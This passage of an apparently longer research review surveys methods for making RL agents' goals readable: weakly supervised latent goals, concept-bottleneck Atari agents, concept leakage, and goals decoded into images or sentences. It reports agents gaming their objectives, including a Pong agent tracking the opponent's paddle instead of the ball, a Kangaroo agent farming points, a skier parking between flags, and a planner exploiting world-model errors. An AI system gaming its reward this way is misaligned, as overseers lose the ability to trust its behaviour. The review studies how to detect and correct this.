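The researchers varied the number of labelled pairs from 128 to 4,096. In a scene with three objects and changing light, the encoder correlations for the object coordinates were between 0.32 and 0.60 with 128 pairs, between 0.80 and 0.86 with 1,024, and between 0.85 and 0.93 with 4,096. The researchers concluded that about 1,024 pairs are enough for a well-organised code and for good performance on all their tasks. Each pair needs an answer for every factor, and this scene has nine, so 1,024 pairs require 9,216 answers. This is a lot of labelling for one scene, though far less work than measuring coordinates.

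In a lifting task, the object's height needed more labelled pairs than the other factors. Its correlation was only 0.69 at 1,024 pairs and reached 0.80 at 4,096. This is probably because the object lay on the ground in about 80% of the images, so about 64% of randomly chosen pairs would show it on the ground in both images and give no information about height. Labellers could probably save effort by choosing pairs in which the factor of interest differs.

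WSC still beat Skew-Fit without labels for the lighting and the gripper's position. This fits Shu and colleagues' theorem, since labels on the object's own coordinates are what make those coordinates consistent. But this result measures only performance, and the paper does not repeat the goal sweep for agents trained without the lighting and gripper labels.

Mistakes in the labels did more damage. Lee and colleagues corrupted labels at random and reported average correlations of around 0.8 when each label had a 5% chance of being corrupted, and between 0.6 and 0.7 when the chance was 10%. Those averages include the gripper and the lighting, which are often easier to encode than the objects. With a single object, the correlations for the object were 0.73 and 0.61 at 5%. At 10% they were 0.52 and 0.50, with intervals of ±0.50 and ±0.27. Human mistakes would probably do less harm than random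 ones, because people mostly make mistakes when two images are nearly the same.

The researchers took 1,285 pictures of a real Franka robot arm (a commercial model) with five coloured blocks, under varying indoor light. They used two cameras because the arm often hid blocks from view. A person labelled the images by comparing the blocks' positions. The researchers then trained the encoder on 1,029 of the images and tested it on the other 256. The correlations between goal dimensions and block positions ranged from 0.51 for the purple block's x coordinate to 0.75 for the red block's.

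These correlations are too low for a person to read positions with any precision, although the paper calls them sufficiently high and suggests that the method may be useful for training real robots. At a correlation of 0.51, the typical error is still 86% of what it would be if the person always guessed the average position, and at 0.75 it is 66%. The researchers did not train a policy on this code, so the results show how well the code tracks the blocks but not whether a real arm would follow it.

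### Building position into the decoder

Another way to get a readable goal is to design the network so that certain numbers can only describe position. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Representation for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, You and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a robot arm that pushes cups. Its method, DR-GRL, encodes an image into 100 numbers, with 49 for the cup's shape, 49 for its colour and 2 for its position.

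The decoder uses the shape and colour numbers to draw the cup in the middle of the table. A separate module then turns the two position numbers into a shift (a, b) and moves every point of the drawn cup:

x′ = x + a and y′ = y + b.

The program adds the shifted cup to a stored picture of the background. The module can't rotate, stretch or recolour the cup, so the position numbers can change the picture only by moving the cup.

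The labels record which attributes two images share, but not the values of those attributes. If two cups have the same colour, the program swaps their colour codes and requires the decoder to reproduce both original images. The decoder can do this only if the colour codes contain nothing about shape or position. The program also blends pictures of the robot in random poses into the training images, so the encoder learns to ignore the arm. The trained agent never succeeded without this step.

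The policy receives four numbers, two for the cup's current position and two for its goal. This makes DR-GRL easier to inspect than WSC in one respect, because a person who could interpret the position code could read the policy's entire input.

In simulation, the arm pushed cups from the training set to within 1 cm of the goal in 85.3% of trials, and cups with new shapes and colours in 84.0%. An agent that received the true coordinates succeeded in 89.3%, while RIG succeeded in 16.0% with familiar cups and 5.3% with new ones. The arm's success rate at such a strict threshold is good evidence that its behaviour followed the goal, and a threshold in centimetres is easier to interpret than a correlation. The shifting module accounted for most of the arm's success. Without the module or practice goals spread evenly over the position code, the success rate was 18.7%. Adding back only the module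 raised it to 75.3%.

The design clearly separates position from appearance, but it may not separate x from y. If the module that produces the shift contains a learned layer, that layer could undo a rotation of the two position numbers, as the second decoder did in the puck example. Qian and colleagues checked the code with t-SNE, a plotting method that keeps similar items close together but does not preserve axes. Their plot shows that cups in nearby places get nearby codes, but not that the first number represents left-to-right position.

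They also moved the policy to a real arm without retraining it. They trained the image network on 90 real photographs and fitted a linear mapping between the position codes for real and simulated images. The real arm succeeded in 73.3% of 30 trials with familiar cups and 70.0% of 30 with new ones. A person reading the codes would need a similar calibration, since the same number could stand for different places in real and simulated images.

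This method is less general because its decoder assumes a single object that slides across a fixed background. Qian and colleagues describe scenes with several objects as unsolved. WSC handled three objects because its designers only had to write a new question for each factor, though its control was less accurate.

### Goals that someone chose in advance

Both methods can represent only the features that the designers picked. If the designers leave out whether the cup is upright, the latent goal has no number for it, and the reward will be the same whether or not the arm knocks the cup over. A person reading the goal would see two accurate coordinates and no sign that the cup had fallen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the factors may take expertise and that adding irrelevant ones could leave the agent "blinded" to parts of the world.

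The numbers in WSC and DR-GRL are commanded goals, which limits what they can reveal about goal misgeneralisation. In the experiments, the outcome usually matched the command in scenes like those used for training. The experiments did not test whether the agent was pursuing a different goal, and an agent that was would display the same two numbers. Lee and colleagues also warn that the encoder learns from labels only before practice begins, so its code may be unreliable in situations the robot meets later.

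In both sets of experiments, programs chose the goals and scored the results. No person read a goal, and nobody had to predict where an object would go or enter new numbers to redirect it. Later studies have given people control over learned robot representations, but the ones closest to this work did not use object positions as goals. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) lets people click on a point in a learned map of styles, such as defensive or aggressive driving. As in WSC, the labels are comparative. A person groups demonstrations that seem similar in style, without giving any of them a number. When the labelled demonstrations show the extremes of each style, training places those extremes at the corners of the map, so a user can find a moderate style by clicking in between.

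In *Learning State Conditioned Linear Mappings for Low-Dimensional Control of Robotic Manipulators* (2024), participants steered an arm through a few learned dimensions, which controlled its movements from moment to moment but did not specify where an object should end up. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people corrected a simulated robot and then rated whether it had changed parts of the task that were already right.

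## Atari agents that must decide through named concepts

A robot arm that uses WSC has two readable numbers for its goal, but it receives the scene as hundreds of unlabelled numbers. Other researchers have named everything the agent can use by adding a concept bottleneck. All information must pass through this layer of human-named quantities, such as "distance to the ball", before the agent chooses an action. The agents in this section have no goal input, so a person has to infer what they are pursuing from the concepts they act on.

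Concept bottlenecks became popular in image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one part of each model turns an X-ray into concepts such as "bone spurs," and a second part turns those concepts into an arthritis grade. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to Atari games with agents called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots.

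### From the screen to an action

A SCoBot chooses each action in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. A relation extractor applies fixed formulas to the list. It calculates, for example, the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector turns these numbers into a move. It begins as a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which learns by reinforcement learning. A program called VIPER then fits a decision tree to the network's choices, and the tree takes over.

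A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in an action. In the game Skiing, one tree steers right when the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels from the player horizontally. The tree itself plays the game, so a person who reads it sees the agent's actual rule rather than a guess about a hidden network.

Converting the network into rules can make the agent play worse. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) used a different conversion method, which produces if-then rules. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a network with the full list of concepts scored 17.4 and the rules extracted from it scored 4.8. With a shorter list of concepts, the network scored 19.0 and the rules scored 15.0.

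### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games, with 20 million frames of play and three random seeds for each game. They compared the SCoBots with ordinary deep agents that learned from the screen image using the same algorithm. The researchers also gave some SCoBots "guidance" by removing concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, adding a reward of their own. The table gives average scores.

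| Game | Random play | Deep agent | SCoBot without guidance | SCoBot with guidance | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 23 | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 0 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
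| Skiing | −17,098 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the deep agents and the SCoBots without guidance, since neither had extra help from the researchers during training. The SCoBots did about as well or better in every game. But the deep agents may have been unusually weak. On an older version of the games, with different training settings, the same kind of deep agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. The results show that an agent can play well through named concepts, but they are weaker evidence that an agent with this bottleneck can match the best deep agents.

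### The paddle that stood in for the ball

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues followed the decisions of a SCoBot trained without guidance, they found that its decision tree relied on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a 99.6% correlation. A rule based on the opponent's paddle therefore worked almost as well during training as one based on the ball, much as "go to the right-hand end" worked as well as "get the coin" in CoinRun.

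Deep agents have no tree to read, so the researchers looked at importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that played sensibly. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play.

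That test alone does not prove that the agents had ignored the ball, because neither kind of agent had ever played a game without a visible opponent. A second altered version avoids this problem by keeping the opponent in view but freezing it after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers the agents' scores. The researchers got their hypothesis from the readable agent, and the altered games supported it even for agents whose reasoning could not be read.

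To fix the problem, Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These agents played ordinary Pong as well as before and could also play against an invisible opponent. Deleting a concept guarantees that a SCoBot cannot use it, but the same correction would be hard to make in an agent that learns from the whole image.

Blüml and colleagues later took 17 Atari games and tested several kinds of agent on altered versions, most of which were easier than the originals. SCoBots' scores fell by 20% overall, the smallest drop among the agents, but people who played altered games adapted far better. Named concepts do not prevent an agent from learning a shortcut, so someone still has to read the agent's rules to notice it.

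### A kangaroo that punched monkeys

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. The trained agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch the monkeys, which also earns points. Unlike the Pong shortcut, this behaviour was a response to a badly chosen reward. It isn't goal misgeneralisation, because the game rewarded it during training.

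The researchers added a reward, based on the kangaroo's position, for moving left on some floors and right on others along the route to the joey. Moving up earned a smaller reward. The guided SCoBots then completed the level, which neither the deep agents nor the unguided SCoBots did. They also scored higher, averaging 4,050 points against 2,777 for the unguided ones. This suggests that punching monkeys was easier to learn than climbing but not the best strategy available, although Delfosse and colleagues say that punching earns more.

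Anyone who watched the game could have seen that the kangaroo was not climbing. The concepts were more useful for the correction, because the researchers could write the new reward in terms of floors and directions. In general, such a reward is a weighted sum of concepts,

R = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …,

where each g is a concept, such as a distance, and each α determines how strongly the agent gains or loses reward for it.

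A readable reward can still have unintended effects. In Skiing, the player must pass between pairs of flags, and the game rewards this only at the end. The researchers first added a reward based on the player's distance from the flags, but the agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there. The researchers then added a reward for speed, and the guided agents improved from −23,004 to −6,530. Every term in the first reward had a clear name, but the researchers discovered the mistake by watching the agent.

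### Who supplied the concepts and who read them

The Pong result is one of the clearest cases of someone using an agent's rules to correct the agent. How far it extends to other agents and readers depends on the experiment's setup.

Delfosse and colleagues chose the concepts themselves and took the objects' positions from the game's memory through a tool called OCAtari, so the concept "vertical distance to the ball" tracked that distance by construction. A robot with a camera can't read positions from memory this way. They simulated a worse detector by randomly missing 5% of objects and adding errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Agents that used a neural network in place of the tree learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

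Grandien and colleagues replaced the memory readings with an object extractor that learned from unlabeled images. In Pong, their best set of rules scored 14.4 with this extractor, close to the 15.0 that the same setup scored with exact positions. In Boxing, the best rules scored 51.8 with the learned extractor and 91.2 with exact positions. In Skiing, the extractor classified many leafy trees as the player. A person reading the rule "turn right if the player is left of the flag" would still find it sensible, even though the object identified as the player might be a tree.

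Only the researchers who designed the SCoBots read the agents' rules, and they already knew the games. A user study could test whether other people would have spotted the Pong shortcut. Large trees may also be hard to read, and the researchers suggest shallower ones for future work.

The human guidance was simulated too, in that the researchers decided in advance which concepts to remove and which rewards to add. They did not always choose well. In Boxing, the guided agents scored 69.0 and the unguided ones 97.1, although the paper lists Boxing among the games in which SCoBots beat deep agents. The researchers had removed previous positions, speeds and velocities for the guided agents, so these agents could tell where their opponent was but not which way it was moving. This may explain the lower score.

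Other agents learn their concepts instead of receiving them from designers. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) trained teams of agents for a simulated battle and worked out afterwards what each concept responded to. One agent's Concept 2 appeared to represent a particular enemy. The concept's value fell as the enemy moved away and dropped sharply when the enemy died. The researchers also fixed single concepts at 0 or 1 while the team played. The unaltered team won all ten test games, but it won none with Concept 9 fixed at 0 and three with it fixed at 1.

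*Prism* (2026) describes a similar test with an agent that plays the board game Go and assigns a numbered concept to each position. Concept 16 was active in 15.4% of positions. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves in those positions with random legal ones, its win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. Removing any other concept lowered the win rate by less than 10 percentage points. Concept 16 clearly covers positions where the choice of move matters, but this test can't show what those positions have in common or whether a person could name it.

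### How a concept value can carry more than its name

When a network learns to produce the concept values, a value can contain information that its name does not describe. Researchers call this concept leakage.

Suppose a robot has a concept called "the door is open", with a value between 0 and 1, and its concept layer and policy are trained together. When the door is open, the network might output 0.93 if a cup is on the left and 0.97 if it is on the right. The policy could use this difference to reach for the cup. A person reading the concept would see an open door both times and learn nothing about the cup. If that person changed 0.93 to 1 to correct it, the robot might reach to the right.

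Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using only digits other than 4 and 5, so the correct value of both concepts was always 0. A second network then predicted from the two concept values whether the digit was odd or even. Its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

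The second network could do this because the concept values were probabilities. A probability depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and some digits look more like a 4 than others. A tiny difference between two low probabilities helped identify the digit. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so leakage can occur even when it is not trained to pass on extra information.

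Training both parts together adds that pressure. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) graded arthritis in knee X-rays with models that had only one concept each. When both parts learned together, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A model that received the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. Since the jointly trained models had lower errors, they must have passed extra information through the concept.

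Some obvious remedies for leakage work only partly. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model spare, unlabelled dimensions for missing information, but the labelled concepts still leaked information. Making the concepts uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the small differences, but a large enough set of rounded concepts can still carry more information than their names indicate. Rounding would also be of little use for a concept such as the ball's height.

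SCoBots that read positions from memory and apply fixed formulas avoid this problem because no network learns the concept values. An agent that learned its object extractor and policy together could have it.

### Measuring leakage and living with it

Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), an example shows a model hiding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", where it helps the model classify a person as male. A more direct measure comes from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For each concept, they calculate

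leakage = [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y),

and replace any negative result with 0. Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the value inside the model, and y is the answer the model has to give. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The leakage is positive if the model's version of the concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does.

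Parisini and colleagues compared two models that were perfectly accurate on pictures of simple shapes, for both the concepts and the final answer. They then replaced the concept values with the true ones. The first model did as well as one trained directly on the true concepts, while the second fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of shortfall was between 0.49 and 0.84. Weak training on the concepts, missing concepts and overly flexible concept values all increased leakage. (In another approach, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also used information theory and tested their measure mainly on artificial data.)

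A low leakage score does not guarantee that the concepts explain the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of about 0.05 to 0.11 for three types of model and 0.002 for a fourth, which scored low because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The Pong shortcut would also score zero when the positions come from memory, because the concept "opponent's height" contained exactly the opponent's height, which happened to reveal the ball's height as well. Leakage scores can detect a misleading label, but not an agent's reliance on the wrong feature when the label is accurate.

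*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Ordinary training requires each value to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. The paper adds a penalty for any part of the value that cannot be predicted from the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the value towards +3 for yes and −3 for no. In the robot example, it would push 0.93 and 0.97 towards the same number.

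*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used another test, retraining models after shuffling the concept labels among the images so that the labels carried no information about the image or the answer. A model that still answers well must be getting its information some other way. In this test and a second one, the paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage, while an older model leaked strongly through its continuous concept values.

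*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because designers can rarely name everything a task requires. Given an incomplete list of 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified bird species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as accurately as the first model.

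Models like this often stop responding properly when someone corrects a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is to include training examples in which the program has already replaced the concepts with their true values. With this training, the model with 500 extra values responded to corrections. It also relied on nearly the same named concepts as the model without leakage. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important named concepts.

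This is a good argument for leakage when people mainly want an accurate model they can correct. It is less convincing for someone who wants to know what an agent is pursuing, because the goal could be in the 500 unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such a model only partly explains its answers, and points out that an incomplete list of concepts gives a partial explanation even without leakage. The leakage experiments described here all used classifiers, not agents, so how much leakage affects reinforcement-learning agents is still an open question.

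### Choosing concepts and correcting them

Designers usually choose the concepts by hand. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice by identifying which situations the agent has to tell apart. For example, the agent needs to move differently when the ball is above the paddle than when it is below, but it can't do so if every concept has the same value in both situations.

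Their method, called DRS, starts from an already trained agent and its estimates Q(s, a) of the future reward for taking action a in state s. The difference between two states is

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

DRS then searches a bank of yes-or-no concepts for a fixed-size set that minimizes the total difference between states the set cannot distinguish. The set must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states that call for different actions, a threshold the researchers chose.

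They prove that the loss in expected reward is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest difference between any two states with the same concept values and γ is the discount factor. This bound is loose. If γ is 0.99, it is 20,000 times ε, so even a small difference between states could in theory allow a large loss.

The researchers tested DRS in five environments: balancing a pole on a cart, finding a key and a door in a small grid, Pong, Boxing, and choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient. The concepts were thresholds on named features, such as "the paddle's height is above 0". Pong had 228 concepts, and in the main comparison DRS could keep a quarter of the available concepts. With perfectly accurate concept values, DRS beat the best of three simpler selection methods by 159% in the pole task, 44% for insulin, 28% in the grid and 5% in Boxing, but did not beat it in Pong.

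For the correction test, Raman and colleagues used networks that had to recognise the concepts from images, and stopped training early so that the networks would make more mistakes. During play, they replaced the networks' predictions for a random half of the chosen concepts with the true values. With these corrections, agents using concepts chosen by DRS earned 87% more reward in the grid than agents using concepts chosen by the best alternative method. The advantage was 40% in the pole task, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

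These percentages compare selection methods after the same amount of correction and do not measure how much reward the correction added. A program supplied the true values, so the results do not account for human mistakes or delays. In Pong, for example, the ball might pass before a user noticed that a concept was wrong.

DRS could also select the kind of shortcut that the SCoBots learned. Its bank of Pong concepts includes the height of the opponent's paddle, which in the ordinary game distinguishes situations almost as well as the ball's height does. If DRS selected this concept, a person could see it in the list of selected concepts, but correcting its value to the paddle's true height would not remove the shortcut.

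## Agents whose latent goals and plans are decoded into pictures or sentences

Some researchers leave an agent's latent vectors unlabelled, rather than restricting the agent to named concepts, and train a second network to translate the vectors into a picture of the goal or a sentence about the plan.

### Planning inside a world model

Most of these agents plan with a world model. A well-known example is Dreamer, a family of agents whose latest version here is DreamerV3. Its latent state has two parts: h, which summarises the past, and z, which describes the present scene. To imagine one step ahead, the agent does the following:

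1. A recurrent network computes the next h from the current latent state and action.
2. A second network, the dynamics predictor, guesses the next z from h, without a camera image.
3. The policy chooses an action from the new latent state.

Repeating these steps gives a sequence of imagined states and actions, called a rollout. As in a VAE, a decoder learns to reconstruct the camera image from each latent state. People can later use the decoder to view states the agent has only imagined.

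Dreamer's policy trains on rollouts, but once trained, it picks each action from the current latent state alone, without using a rollout. A rollout is therefore a forecast of what the policy will do.

### A manager that sets goals and a decoder that draws them

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, an agent whose latent goals influence its actions. One policy, the manager, picks a new goal every eight steps. A second policy, the worker, takes that goal as input and moves the body to try to reach it.

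Each goal is a vector of 1,024 numbers in the world model's latent space. That is too many for the manager to choose directly, so it chooses eight codes with eight options each, which allows about 16.8 million combinations. A small network expands the codes into the full vector g. The worker's reward for reaching latent state s is

r = (g/m) · (s/m),

where m is the length of the longer of the two vectors. If s points in the same direction as g but is half as long, the reward is 0.5. It reaches 1 only when the two vectors match.

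In the standard version of Director, only the manager earns reward for the task, so the worker can contribute only by pursuing the manager's goals. This version still learned to solve all four simulated mazes, in which a four-legged robot saw its surroundings through its own camera. This is good evidence that behaviour follows the latent goals, at least closely enough to get through a maze. Hafner and colleagues also tested a version whose worker earned task reward. It performed better on standard benchmarks, but its goals are a less complete guide to what the worker will do.

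The world model's decoder can turn the latent goal g into an image. In one maze, the goal images showed a purple wall in the middle, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind it. In the survival game Crafter, they showed more wood and stone in the inventory. At nightfall, they showed a small cave or island where the player could hide from monsters.

In a different 3D maze, the images showed the animation that plays when the agent collects the reward object and is teleported elsewhere. These two events always happened together, so the images can't show which one was the manager's goal, as with the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

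These images are illustrations from selected episodes. Hafner and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the agent's behaviour from them, which would probably be hard. The manager often sets goals much further than eight steps away, so it may replace a goal before the worker reaches it. Each goal is also a complete scene, so if a goal image shows a cave and three pieces of wood, a viewer can't tell whether the manager chose it for the cave or the wood. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future agents could mask the parts of a goal that don't matter.

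A picture can also leave out an important part of a goal. For a simulated two-legged walker, the images showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the manager's goal probably also included high forward speed, which the latent vector can contain but a still image can't show. A running walker and one falling forward could look the same in a single frame.

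### What a blurred goal image means

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of goals to find out why a planner was failing. The team added a layer of latent subgoals to LeWorldModel, a world model that learns without reconstructing images, and trained a decoder only for analysis. The main task, PushT, was to push a T-shaped block to a target position.

When the target was 50 steps away, the planner succeeded in 38.7% of trials using subgoals it had generated, and in 73.3% using real intermediate scenes from recorded demonstrations. The decoded pictures of the generated subgoals were blurred and did not clearly show where the block was, which may explain the difference.

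The planner searches for a sequence of latent "macro-actions", each summarising several movements, whose predicted end point is close to the goal. This search exploited weaknesses in the world model. For the sequences it selected, the error at the final stage was only 0.011, compared with 0.216 for real macro-actions, so a picture of the plan's last step would probably have looked excellent. But the error at the first subgoal was 0.347, compared with 0.081 for real macro-actions. Restricting the search to macro-actions similar to those in the training data made the subgoal pictures sharper and raised success to 48.7%, and success rose to 64.0% when the planner also fixed its subgoals at the start of each attempt.

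Blur can also come from the decoder. *LePlanner* (2026) also trained a decoder for PushT after the world model was finished, and warns that it was not accurate enough "to treat blur as evidence about the model". Caselli and colleagues' diagnosis is more reliable because the same decoder produced both the blurred and the sharp subgoals, and because they also measured the errors in latent space.

### Turning a plan into a sentence

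A sentence can describe changes over time that a still picture can't. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) trained a translator alongside DreamerV3. They call the method Somniloquy (sleep talking) because Dreamer's imagined rollouts are known as dreams.

The training sentences come from a narrator, a hand-written program that reads the simulator's true state and describes what the agent did. The translator, a transformer, learns to produce these sentences from sequences of latent states in the agent's past experience. After training it needs only the latent states, so it can describe a rollout before the agent acts.

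By default, training on translation errors also adjusts the world model, which pushes its latent states towards being translatable. Barker and Leonetti compared this with a version that adjusted only the translator. The two versions translated about equally well, so Dreamer's ordinary latent states must already have contained most of what the translations described. Agents with the adjusted world model seemed to earn more reward in AI2THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen, but there was no significant difference in Crafter.

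To score a translation, the researchers translated a 16-step plan, carried out the plan, and compared the sentence with the narrator's account of what had happened. Their measure was BLEU-4, a standard score for machine translation:

BLEU-4 = B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼.

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the translation that also appear in the reference sentence, and B lowers the score of translations that are too short. A perfect match scores 1.

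The scores, averaged over five training runs with 15 test episodes at each evaluation, were consistently high in Crafter, and lower and more variable in AI2THOR. But BLEU-4 is a poor measure of how serious the mistakes were. If the narrator's sentence is "the agent collects wood then walks to the table", a translation with "stone" in place of "wood" scores 0.60. One with "lava", which kills the player in Crafter, in place of "table" scores higher, at 0.86, because a wrong word at the end of a sentence disrupts fewer word sequences.

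The test was also easier because the Crafter world was identical in every episode of a training run. In a fixed world without chance events, a translator might learn which sentences go with which places and movements. The results do not show how well it would describe plans in a new world.

When events are random, even a perfect translation of one rollout can differ from what happens. For this case Barker and Leonetti built a small gridworld (in a toolkit called MiniGrid) with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. They translated 30 rollouts from each starting state and counted how often each destination appeared in the sentences. They then computed the total variation distance from the true probabilities,

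TVD = ½ Σ |p(x) − p̂(x)|,

where p(x) is the true probability of destination x and p̂(x) is its share of the translations. If a teleporter has two equally likely destinations and 18 of the 30 translations name the first, the distance is 0.1. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.07 in this example, even with a perfect model. Barker and Leonetti describe the match with the true probabilities as only somewhat accurate.

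### Setting a goal in words

The translator can also be used to reward an agent. Barker and Leonetti trained a world model, without any reward, on 50,000 steps of random movement in BabyAI, a gridworld for testing how well agents follow instructions. They then froze the model and trained a separate policy inside it for each of four goals: go to the red key, the blue ball, the green ball or the purple box. During each rollout, the program translated the imagined states so far and gave a reward of 1 at the first state where the translation contained the goal phrase.

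After 100 policy updates, all four policies reached their goals in 100% of tests in the real gridworld. This is stronger evidence that the translator is accurate than a high BLEU-4 score, because if the translator had confused the blue ball with the green one, the policy would have gone to the wrong object. The perfect success rate also rules out the possibility that a policy learned to seek out imagined states that the translator mislabels, much as the PushT planner exploited its world model.

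The task was easy, though. The layout never changed, and policies trained with the true reward, or with a cruder rule that rewarded only the last state of a rollout, also reached 100% after 100 updates. A person also can't redirect a trained agent by editing its sentence. A new goal requires a new policy, although the policy can learn entirely inside the existing world model.

### What the sentence can leave out

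The translator can only use words that the narrator uses. One of Barker and Leonetti's examples is a household robot that plans to carry red wine through a newly carpeted room. If the narrator's rules mention rooms and glasses but not carpets, the translation will be accurate but won't warn the owner about the carpet. An agent with a concept bottleneck can't use concepts its designers leave out, but Somniloquy's agent still has the whole latent state, including anything the narrator never mentions.

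When a sentence turns out wrong, Barker and Leonetti can't tell whether the error came from the world model or the translator. Suppose the sentence says the agent will collect wood, but the agent collects nothing. The world model may have wrongly predicted that the agent would get the wood, and the translator described that prediction accurately. In that case, the sentence was right about what the agent expected to happen. Or the world model may have correctly predicted failure, and the translator described it wrongly.

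Even a perfect translation covers only the agent's next 16 steps and does not explain their purpose. Barker and Leonetti describe their sentences as translations of what the agent will do, not explanations of why. For the CoinRun agent, "jump over the obstacle and move right" would accurately describe the plan whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

### Describing the plans of a real robot

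Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) developed a related method, FOREWARN, at about the same time in *From Foresight to Forethought*. They trained a DreamerV3 world model on recordings of a real robot arm, froze it, and then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B, a model that handles both text and images, to describe the predicted latent states. People wrote the training descriptions, which included details such as whether the arm would grasp a cup by its handle or its rim. The language model therefore has a wider vocabulary than a rule-based narrator, but the translation requires far more parameters than Somniloquy's.

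The researchers themselves judged whether each description was correct by comparing it with what the arm did. The table gives the descriptions' average accuracy for picking up a cup and a bag of crisps.

| What the language model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Latent states encoded from the real future images | 0.85 |
| Latent states predicted by the world model (FOREWARN) | 0.82 |
| The current image and the planned movements as text | 0.37 |
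| Real future images | 0.52 |
| Images decoded from the predicted latent states | 0.35 |

The first two rows help with the problem Barker and Leonetti could not resolve. Replacing predicted states with states encoded from real images removes the world model's forecasting errors but raises accuracy by only 0.03. Most of the remaining mistakes must therefore come from the encoder or the description.

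The last two rows are not a fair test of pictures, because GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was given the images without any fine-tuning, while Llama had been fine-tuned on this kind of description. GPT-4o did poorly even with real photographs, so its low score with decoded ones does not show that the decoder had lost the relevant information, and people might have done better.

FOREWARN also uses its descriptions to choose what the arm does. The arm's policy proposes six plans, and the language model describes each predicted outcome, then picks the plan that best fits the instructions. The arm's success rate rose from 30% to 80% with the cup, from 20% to 70% with the bag, and from 10% to 70% when moving a fork into a bowl.

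A classifier that picked plans directly from the latent states did equally well on these tasks. The researchers then changed the instructions, for example by adding that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the arm should grasp the rim. FOREWARN succeeded in 60% to 80% of trials on the three tasks, and the classifier in 0% to 20%. With only 20 trials per task, the rates are uncertain, but the difference is large. Readable descriptions helped correct the robot's choice when the instructions changed, although a language model read them, not a person.

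### Testing whether the descriptions are faithful

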